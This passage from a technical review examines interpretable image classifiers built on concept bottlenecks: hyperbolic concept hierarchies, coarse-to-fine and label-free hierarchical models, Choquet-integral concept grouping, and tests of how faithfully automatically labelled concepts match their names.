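If "school" is active for a picture, "building" should be too. Uyterlinde and colleagues measured how often this held for pairs of concepts that WordNet confirms, 1,503 for SUN397 and 829 for ImageNet. They gave the flat models as many active concepts as the hyperbolic one. The last column shows a CLIP model that others trained to respect hierarchies in flat space, using 20 times as much data.

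| Dataset and η | Flat, CLIP, 20 million pairs (%) | Hyperbolic (%) | Flat, trained on hierarchies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, 1.4 | 43 | 54 | 62 |
| SUN397, 1.2 | 8 | 17 | 14 |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 59 | 75 | 82 |
| ImageNet, 1.2 | 16 | 33 | 20 |

For each dataset, the upper row uses the η from the main experiments. At that setting, the hyperbolic model is more consistent than an ordinary flat model but less consistent than the flat model trained on hierarchies. At the strictest setting, η = 1.2, it is more consistent than the hierarchy-trained flat model on both datasets, but all the models are inconsistent most of the time. On SUN397, it is also slightly more consistent than that model at the loosest setting, η = 1.5, by 84% to 80%.

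On SUN397, almost half of the active child concepts had an inactive parent, although Uyterlinde and colleagues describe the activations as hierarchically consistent by construction. This can happen because the cones nest only if the child lies inside the parent's cone, which HyCoCLIP does not always ensure, and because an η above 1 also accepts images outside the cones.

### Switching off a concept and its descendants

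When a person switches off "animal", the model also switches off every concept that it treats as a descendant. A concept counts as one if

φ < η_text · ω,

where φ is now the angle from the parent to the other concept, and ω is the parent's half-angle. The threshold depends on the parent's distance from the centre:

η_text = 8.62 · (r − 0.09).

For "animal", with an r of 0.3, η_text is 1.81 and the limit is 1.81 × 57°, or about 104°. The model also switches off "dog" if it is at 80°, but leaves "bus" unchanged if it is at 125°.

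To find this formula, the researchers collected about 10,000 WordNet pairs, starting from words such as "mammal", "tool" and "structure". They removed pairs in which either word was too close to the centre or the parent was farther out than the child, which left 4,504. For each remaining pair, they calculated how much the parent's cone would have to widen to include the child, then fitted a straight line to the results. The correlation with r was 0.73.

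The fitted line runs through the middle of the data, leaving roughly half of the pairs above it, so the rule would miss about half of the true descendants it was fitted to. The fit also excludes the pairs that HyCoCLIP placed in the wrong order, which makes the fit look better than the model's own hierarchy.

The formula also nearly cancels the narrowing of the cones. For every r between 0.27 and 0.6, the limit is between about 103° and 110°, so the rule is close to using a single fixed angle. Because this angle is greater than 90°, two concepts at the same distance from the centre and in similar directions can each count as a descendant of the other, which a real order from general to specific would not allow.

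One of the paper's examples shows a related error. The model mistakes a locker room for a server room. When a person switches off "electrical equipment", the model also switches off "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment", and its answer changes to "locker room". A circuit breaker is electrical equipment, but "technical equipment" is a broader term than "electrical equipment", so the correction fixed the answer partly by treating a more general concept as a descendant.

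In a larger test, the researchers simulated a person who weakens the concept that contributes most to a wrong answer despite being absent from the picture. This led to the correct class for 19% more images than in a flat model. They also gave the flat model a version of the rule that used WordNet's hierarchy. This made no difference, but it had little chance of doing so, because only 101 of the 613 CIFAR-100 concepts are in WordNet and none of the concepts that contributed most had usable children there.

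The hyperbolic model may therefore do better because it orders concepts correctly, or because each correction removes several related concepts at once. A useful control would let a correction in the flat model also remove the concepts most similar to the corrected one. Measuring consistency again after each correction would also help, since the figures above cover only the model's original activations.

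Under this rule, switching off "animal" also switches off "dog", but confirming "dog" does not switch on "animal". In the model by Hill and colleagues, which discovers its sub-concepts, confirming a sub-concept also confirms its parent.

### How a wrong order would show

An error in the lattice starts as a wrong or missing cross in the table. If someone marked the orca as a bird, "bird" would apply to all four animals and no longer distinguish between them. The penguin would lose its own formal concept, because the orca would now have both of the penguin's attributes. The lattice would shrink from eight formal concepts to six, but those six would still be in a valid order, so nothing in the lattice would reveal the mistake.

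Vemuri and colleagues' data contain such a mistake, listing both "fish" and "mammal" as attributes of the electric ray in ImageNet100. Other attributes describe where people usually photograph an animal. The Komodo dragon has "a zoo", "a fence" and "a heat lamp", so a photograph of one in the wild gets these labels too. A network that learned the table well would repeat the errors for every image of the class, and its attribute accuracy would still be high because the test uses the same table. The best way to find these errors is to read the table, which is practical for 100 classes with about 18 attributes each. Correcting a cross then requires recomputing the lattice and retraining the network.

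Errors in the learned geometry are less regular. A child may be active without its parent in some pictures but not in others, and a correction may switch off an unrelated concept. Comparing the order with WordNet reveals some of these errors, but most concepts are phrases that WordNet does not contain. The errors also can't be fixed by correcting a single entry, because each concept's position depends on everything HyCoCLIP learned from its 20 million pairs.

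However, the model can list the descendants of any concept before anyone uses the rule. A person who saw "technical equipment" on the list for "electrical equipment" could remove it without retraining.

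## Several concept layers learned without concept labels

Like the hyperbolic model, three other image classifiers use a vision-language model to reduce annotation, but they arrange their concepts in two layers. The first links the layers with a fixed table and the second with extra training losses, while in the third the grouping emerges during training.

Annotating every photograph in CUB with all 312 attributes takes about 3.7 million labels, while CLIP can process a whole dataset in minutes. But without those labels, it is much harder to tell whether a unit called "red bill" detects red bills.

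### Whole images and patches

*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2024) addresses the problem that a model scoring concepts from a whole image may recognise an elephant and give tusks a high score even if the picture does not show them. The paper's classifier therefore has two levels. The upper level compares the whole image with general concepts, and the lower level cuts the image into 16 patches and compares each patch with finer concepts. Both levels predict the same classes.

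The model uses CLIP's image features to estimate the probability that each concept is relevant. After training, it switches on every concept whose probability is above 5%. Concepts that are off contribute nothing to the decision.

In the version used for birds and scenes, a fixed table B links the levels. It contains a 1 wherever a fine concept belongs to a general one, and a 0 elsewhere. If z_H holds the general switches and z_L the fine switches for one patch, the fine concepts that the model may use are proportional to

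(B z_H) · z_L,

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose the general concepts "black swan" and "mallard" are on. The table lists "red bill" under the first and "green head" under the second, so the lower level may use both. If a patch switches on "fur", the result is still 0, because the table lists fur under neither bird. Fur would become available if "otter" were also on.

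The general concepts in the experiments are the names of the classes. At the upper level, the explanation for "black swan" may therefore amount to little more than the picture's resemblance to the phrase "black swan". The link also passes this information to the lower level, whose accuracy rose with the link from 59.6% to 73.2% on CUB and from 58.2% to 78.5% on ImageNet. Panousis and colleagues attribute the gain to context from the upper level, but some of that context is a list of likely answers. Giving the lower classifier only the list of permitted concepts, without patch scores, would show how much of its accuracy comes from the patches.

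The restriction is also loose for birds. On average, half of the 200 species names were active for each photograph, so the table rules out an attribute only if none of those roughly 100 species has it.

CUB's annotations allow a direct check of the switches. Panousis and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes marked by both the model and the annotator divided by the number marked by either. For individual photographs it was 17.6%, compared with 9.5% for a similar model without the hierarchy. Ordinary accuracy was much higher, at 81%, only because most attributes are absent from most pictures. Measured against summaries for each species, the index was 32.5%, compared with 17.2% without the hierarchy. However, the bird table came from such a summary, so the model had already been given some of the information it was tested on. The bird model therefore did use human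 concept labels, though only at the level of species.

Another result suggests that the model can switch on concepts that aren't visible in the picture. At the lower level, it switched on concepts with a middling similarity to a patch more often than those with the highest similarity. Training rewards the switches for helping to classify the picture, whether or not the switched-on concepts describe it.

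### Basic categories and specific classes

Panousis and colleagues assume that the relations between concepts are known beforehand. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, do without a table of these relations. They draw on the finding that people usually name an object at a middle level first, such as "dog" before "border collie". One level of their model predicts the broad category from general concepts, and another predicts the specific class from finer ones.

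If a dataset has no broad categories, GPT-4 groups its classes into them, for example sorting ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 categories. GPT-4 then lists phrases for the important features of each category and class, and for things often seen nearby. Two concept layers take the same image features as input. Each unit in these layers corresponds to one phrase and learns to reproduce CLIP's similarities between that phrase and the training images. Each layer feeds its own classifier, which uses only a small number of concepts.

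The model is trained without labels showing that "black and white fur" is a kind of "fur". Two additional losses are meant to keep the levels consistent.

The visual consistency loss concerns where each layer gets its evidence. For each layer, the method computes a map of how strongly each part of the image affects the sum of the concept scores. The loss is the squared difference between the maps:

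L_vis = ‖M_general − M_specific‖².

Suppose an image has four regions, with a general map of (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and a specific map of (0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.7). The loss is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98, and training reduces it by making the maps more similar. The loss would be 0 if the two maps were identical, whether they highlighted a dog or the grass behind it. Because each map combines all the concepts in a layer, the loss does not determine which specific concept belongs to which general one.

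The semantic consistency loss applies to the answers. It puts the scores for all categories and all classes into one softmax, so that their probabilities add up to 1, and then computes

L_sem = −log p(true class) − log p(true category).

The lowest possible value is 1.39, when each of the two correct labels has a probability of 0.5. If a picture of a golden retriever gets 0.5 for "golden retriever", 0.45 for "cat" and only 0.05 for "dog", the loss is 3.69. Xie and colleagues describe this as a penalty for answers that conflict with the hierarchy. But the formula contains only the probabilities of the correct labels, so if those stay the same, the loss is the same whether or not two wrong answers agree with each other.

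With this loss, the predicted class belonged to the predicted category for 84.4% of ImageNet pictures, up from 80.8%. About one picture in six still received contradictory predictions, such as a breed of dog and the category "cat". On birds, agreement rose from 87.5% to 89.6%.

The table compares the model with a label-free concept bottleneck model that has a single layer of concepts. The last column comes from a network with two classifiers but no concepts.

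| Dataset | Single layer, specific class (%) | Two levels, specific class (%) | Two levels, broad category (%) | No concepts, broad category (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 73.6 | 72.4 |
| Birds (CUB) | 74.3 | 75.4 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 43.7 | 47.6 | 57.9 | 62.7 |
| ImageNet | 72.0 | 75.5 | 81.5 | 82.5 |

The two-level model is more accurate than the single-layer one on every dataset. Enlarging the single layer to the same total number of concepts added only about 0.1 points on birds and ImageNet, so the extra concepts don't explain the difference. Without the two losses and the second round of training that accompanies the semantic loss, the two-level model scored 72.0% on ImageNet and 73.9% on birds, no better than the single-layer model. The second round also retrains the remaining weights without the penalty that had kept them small, and this alone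 might improve accuracy.

On ImageNet, the general classifier gets the category right 81.5% of the time, less often than looking up the category of the specific classifier's prediction (87.8%). The specific classifier normally doesn't use the general one's answer, so an explanation that runs from "dog" to "Tibetan mastiff" describes two parallel classifications, although it reads like a chain of reasoning. The category restricts the choice of class only when a person corrects it.

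Xie and colleagues asked 50 people to rate explanations of 35 ImageNet pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. The two-level model averaged 3.39 for how well its explanations helped people understand the classification, compared with 2.85 for the single-layer model. For accuracy, the averages were 3.38 and 2.84. The raters preferred the two-level explanations, but they could only judge whether the concepts suited the picture and the class, not whether the model had used those concepts for the reasons their names suggest. Asking people to predict the model's answers or spot its mistakes would have been a harder test.

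### Combining concepts with a Choquet integral

CLIP's scores for related concepts tend to rise and fall together. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) give the example of a cat photographed from the front, which gets a high score for "tail" even if no tail is visible. They accept this overlap and merge related concepts into a few groups, called nodes. One layer combines the concept scores into eight nodes, and a second combines the nodes into class scores. Training determines what goes into each node.

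Both layers use the Choquet integral, a way of combining scores that takes account of how they interact. It starts from a function μ that gives every set of concepts a value between 0, for the empty set, and 1, for all of them. Adding a concept to a set can never lower its value. If the scores from lowest to highest are u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₚ, and u₀ is 0, the integral is

C = Σᵢ (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁) · μ(Aᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the set of concepts with the i-th score and all higher ones.

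Suppose "ears" has a score of 0.9 and "muzzle" 0.2. Both concepts reach 0.2, so that part counts in full. Only "ears" covers the remaining 0.7, and its value under μ determines how much of this counts:

| Value of each concept alone | Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0 | 0.2, the lower score | Both needed |
| 1 | 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 | 0.9, the higher score | Either suffices |
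| 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.55, the average | Each can partly replace the other |

A weighted sum can produce only the last of these. For "both needed", the sum must be 0 when only one concept is fully present, so both weights must be 0, and the sum cannot reach 1 when both are present. For "either suffices", both weights must be 1, so the sum is 2 when both concepts are present. Applying a threshold to the sum solves this for a yes-or-no answer but discards the degrees.

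With many concepts, μ would need a value for every possible set. CHOQOLATE therefore allows interactions only between pairs:

C(u) = Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ + Σ (bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + cⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ)),

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A large b means that both concepts are needed, and a large c that either suffices. With weights of 0.2 for "ears", 0.1 for "muzzle" and 0.7 for their minimum, the example gives 0.18 + 0.02 + 0.14 = 0.34. V-Dem's electoral democracy index makes a similar compromise between necessary and replaceable components, although it uses a product instead of a minimum.

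Raising a concept's score can never lower the result, so a node cannot express the XOR rule for the hall light or use the absence of ears as evidence for a car. The number of weights is another limit. Each node needs as many weights as the square of the number of concepts, which is about 51,000 for the 226 bird concepts.

### How the groups form

The weights in each integral compete, because they must add up to 1. For a single layer, Kazmierczak and colleagues show that the gradient for the parameter behind weight wᵢ is

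(ŷ − y) · wᵢ · (φᵢ − C),

where ŷ is the predicted probability of the class, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, φᵢ is the score, minimum or maximum that the weight multiplies, and C is the integral's output. For the correct class, training strengthens terms that are above the output and weakens those below it. A weight close to zero hardly changes, so concepts that fall behind early tend to stay out.

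This matches the results on COCO, where the task was to recognise types of places from everyday objects. In one node, "frisbee" quickly gained most of the weight. Related concepts then gained some, while the weights of unrelated ones fell to zero. Small early differences could determine which concept a node forms around. Repeating the training would show how often the same groups form.

The next table compares CHOQOLATE with the best result among four other methods that also had eight nodes. Concentration is close to 1 when a node depends on few concepts. Coherence is close to 1 when the CLIP scores of those concepts are strongly correlated.

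| Dataset | Accuracy, CHOQOLATE / best other (%) | Concentration | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, dogs and cars | 95.1 / 96.7 | 0.92 / 0.40 | 0.68 / 0.61 |
| Architectural styles | 68.9 / 58.1 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.49 / 0.58 |
| Types of places (COCO) | 64.2 / 56.9 | 0.78 / 0.43 | 0.41 / 0.41 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 34.2 / 35.8 | 0.98 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.39 |

CHOQOLATE's nodes depend on far fewer concepts than the other methods' nodes, usually without a loss of accuracy. On the first dataset, one node combined ears, muzzle and torso, and another combined bodywork, number plate and engine. The bird result is less certain because another experiment in the paper, described as using the standard configuration, gives 54.6% accuracy on the same 200 species.

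The Choquet integral itself may contribute little. On COCO, adding the minimum and maximum terms to a model with competing weights barely changed its accuracy or the quality of its nodes. The nodes improved when Kazmierczak and colleagues also penalised those terms. Since the weights add up to 1, the penalty moves weight back to single concepts, which brings the model closer to an ordinary weighted average. The competition between weights seems to matter more than the ability to express "both" and "either".

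The explanations also hide this distinction. Kazmierczak and colleagues show each node as a word cloud, in which a concept's size is its Shapley value,

aⱼ + ½ Σₗ (bⱼₗ + cⱼₗ).

Each concept in a node made of one pair gets one half in either case, as with SHAP scores. A reader would have to look at the weights b and c to tell the two cases apart.

### Removing concepts after training

CHOQOLATE lets a user delete a concept by setting all its weights to zero and rescaling the rest. The effect of a deletion gives some evidence about what the concept means. In one test, a classifier had to separate landbirds from waterbirds, but in 95% of the training pictures the background matched the type of bird. Kazmierczak and colleagues deleted nine background concepts, including "sea" and "trees", and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 46.5% to 68.3%. If those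 concepts had carried no information about the background, deleting them should not have helped.

The other test was to classify whether a person was blond, which was correlated with gender in the data. Deleting 12 concepts related to gender raised accuracy for the worst group from 23.9% to 37.8%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The remaining concepts may have carried some information about gender, as CLIP's overlapping scores would suggest. Accuracy for the worst group also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 to 12 points after deletion.

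### How well the substitute labels match human ones

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic concept labels with human ones. CLIP's labels for birds had a precision of 53% and a recall of 58%, averaged over concepts. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the best of three models reached only 69% precision and 67% recall. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions, did much better on birds, with 97% precision and 90% recall. These figures may be too favourable. De Santis and colleagues point out that the concept model built on this detector uses the image's class when it labels concepts, and the cleaned labels in CUB, the bird dataset, also depend on the class.

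The models answered accurately even when they learned the concepts poorly, so the accuracy of their final answers did not reveal how good the concepts were. On the faces, every model had an F1 score of at least 0.95 for the final answer. The average ROC-AUC for concepts was 0.75 with human labels and between 0.32 and 0.51 with automatic ones. The lowest values are strange because they are worse than guessing, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

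Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) offer a clearer test in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, using artificial pictures of shapes whose true concepts are known. They trained models on different concept labels, then replaced each model's final classifier with the correct rule from concepts to classes. A model should still classify the pictures correctly if its concepts match their names.

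| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy (%) | Class accuracy, learned classifier (%) | Class accuracy, correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

With Grounding DINO's labels, the learned classifier was always right, but the correct rule did little better than guessing among the 36 classes. The learned classifier evidently used concept scores that did not represent their intended concepts.

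The first row shows that label errors are not always harmful. Let c̃ be the substitute label, c* the true label and f(x) the image features. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training on c̃ can still give the right concept if the average of (c̃ − c*) · f(x) is zero, meaning that the errors are unrelated to the features. Random errors meet this condition and largely cancel out. But if a vision-language model reports a boat wherever it detects water, the "boat" unit learns to detect water, and more images of the same kind will not correct it.

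Simple shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs that these vision-language models learned from, so the failures may be smaller on ordinary pictures. Still, the result is relevant to Xie and colleagues' model, whose concept units also learn from CLIP's similarities. Researchers could easily test the coarse-to-fine model in a similar way, because its table already lists the attributes of each bird species. They could choose the species whose list best matches the active attributes and measure how much accuracy remains.

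### Checking names with few or no labels

When there are no true labels, another model can judge the concepts. In *CFM* (2026), GPT-5-mini checks whether each of a model's ten strongest concepts is present in a picture. The test repeats this with random concepts from the same list, because a list of common objects would often be right by chance. CFM's concepts beat the random ones by 42.8 percentage points. This is better evidence than class accuracy, but the judge may share the first model's mistakes. A unit can also pass by responding to something that usually accompanies the named concept, such as water in pictures of boats.

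Changing the picture is a stronger check. If a unit called "red bill" still has a high score after someone recolours the bill, it is probably responding to something else. *AnyBottle* (2026) recommends such tests for automatically named concepts, followed by a human check, and keeps only a few dozen concepts so that both remain practical. A person may also notice that a correctly named concept is a bad reason for the decision. CHOQOLATE's eight short word clouds would be easy for a person to review, but its coherence score can't replace that review, because "tail" and "muzzle" can have correlated scores in pictures that show no tail.

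A small number of human labels may be enough to restore a reference. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) used expert labels for as little as 1% of the images and extended them to the rest with a Gaussian process. This statistical method gives similar predictions for images that are close together in the vision-language model's numerical space. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, which helps to choose the concepts experts should label next. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those from vision-language labels alone. In a collection of 5,000 images, however, 1% is only 50 images, which is too few to test rare concepts reliably. Researchers would need to deliberately include images likely to show those concepts and set aside some labels for testing.
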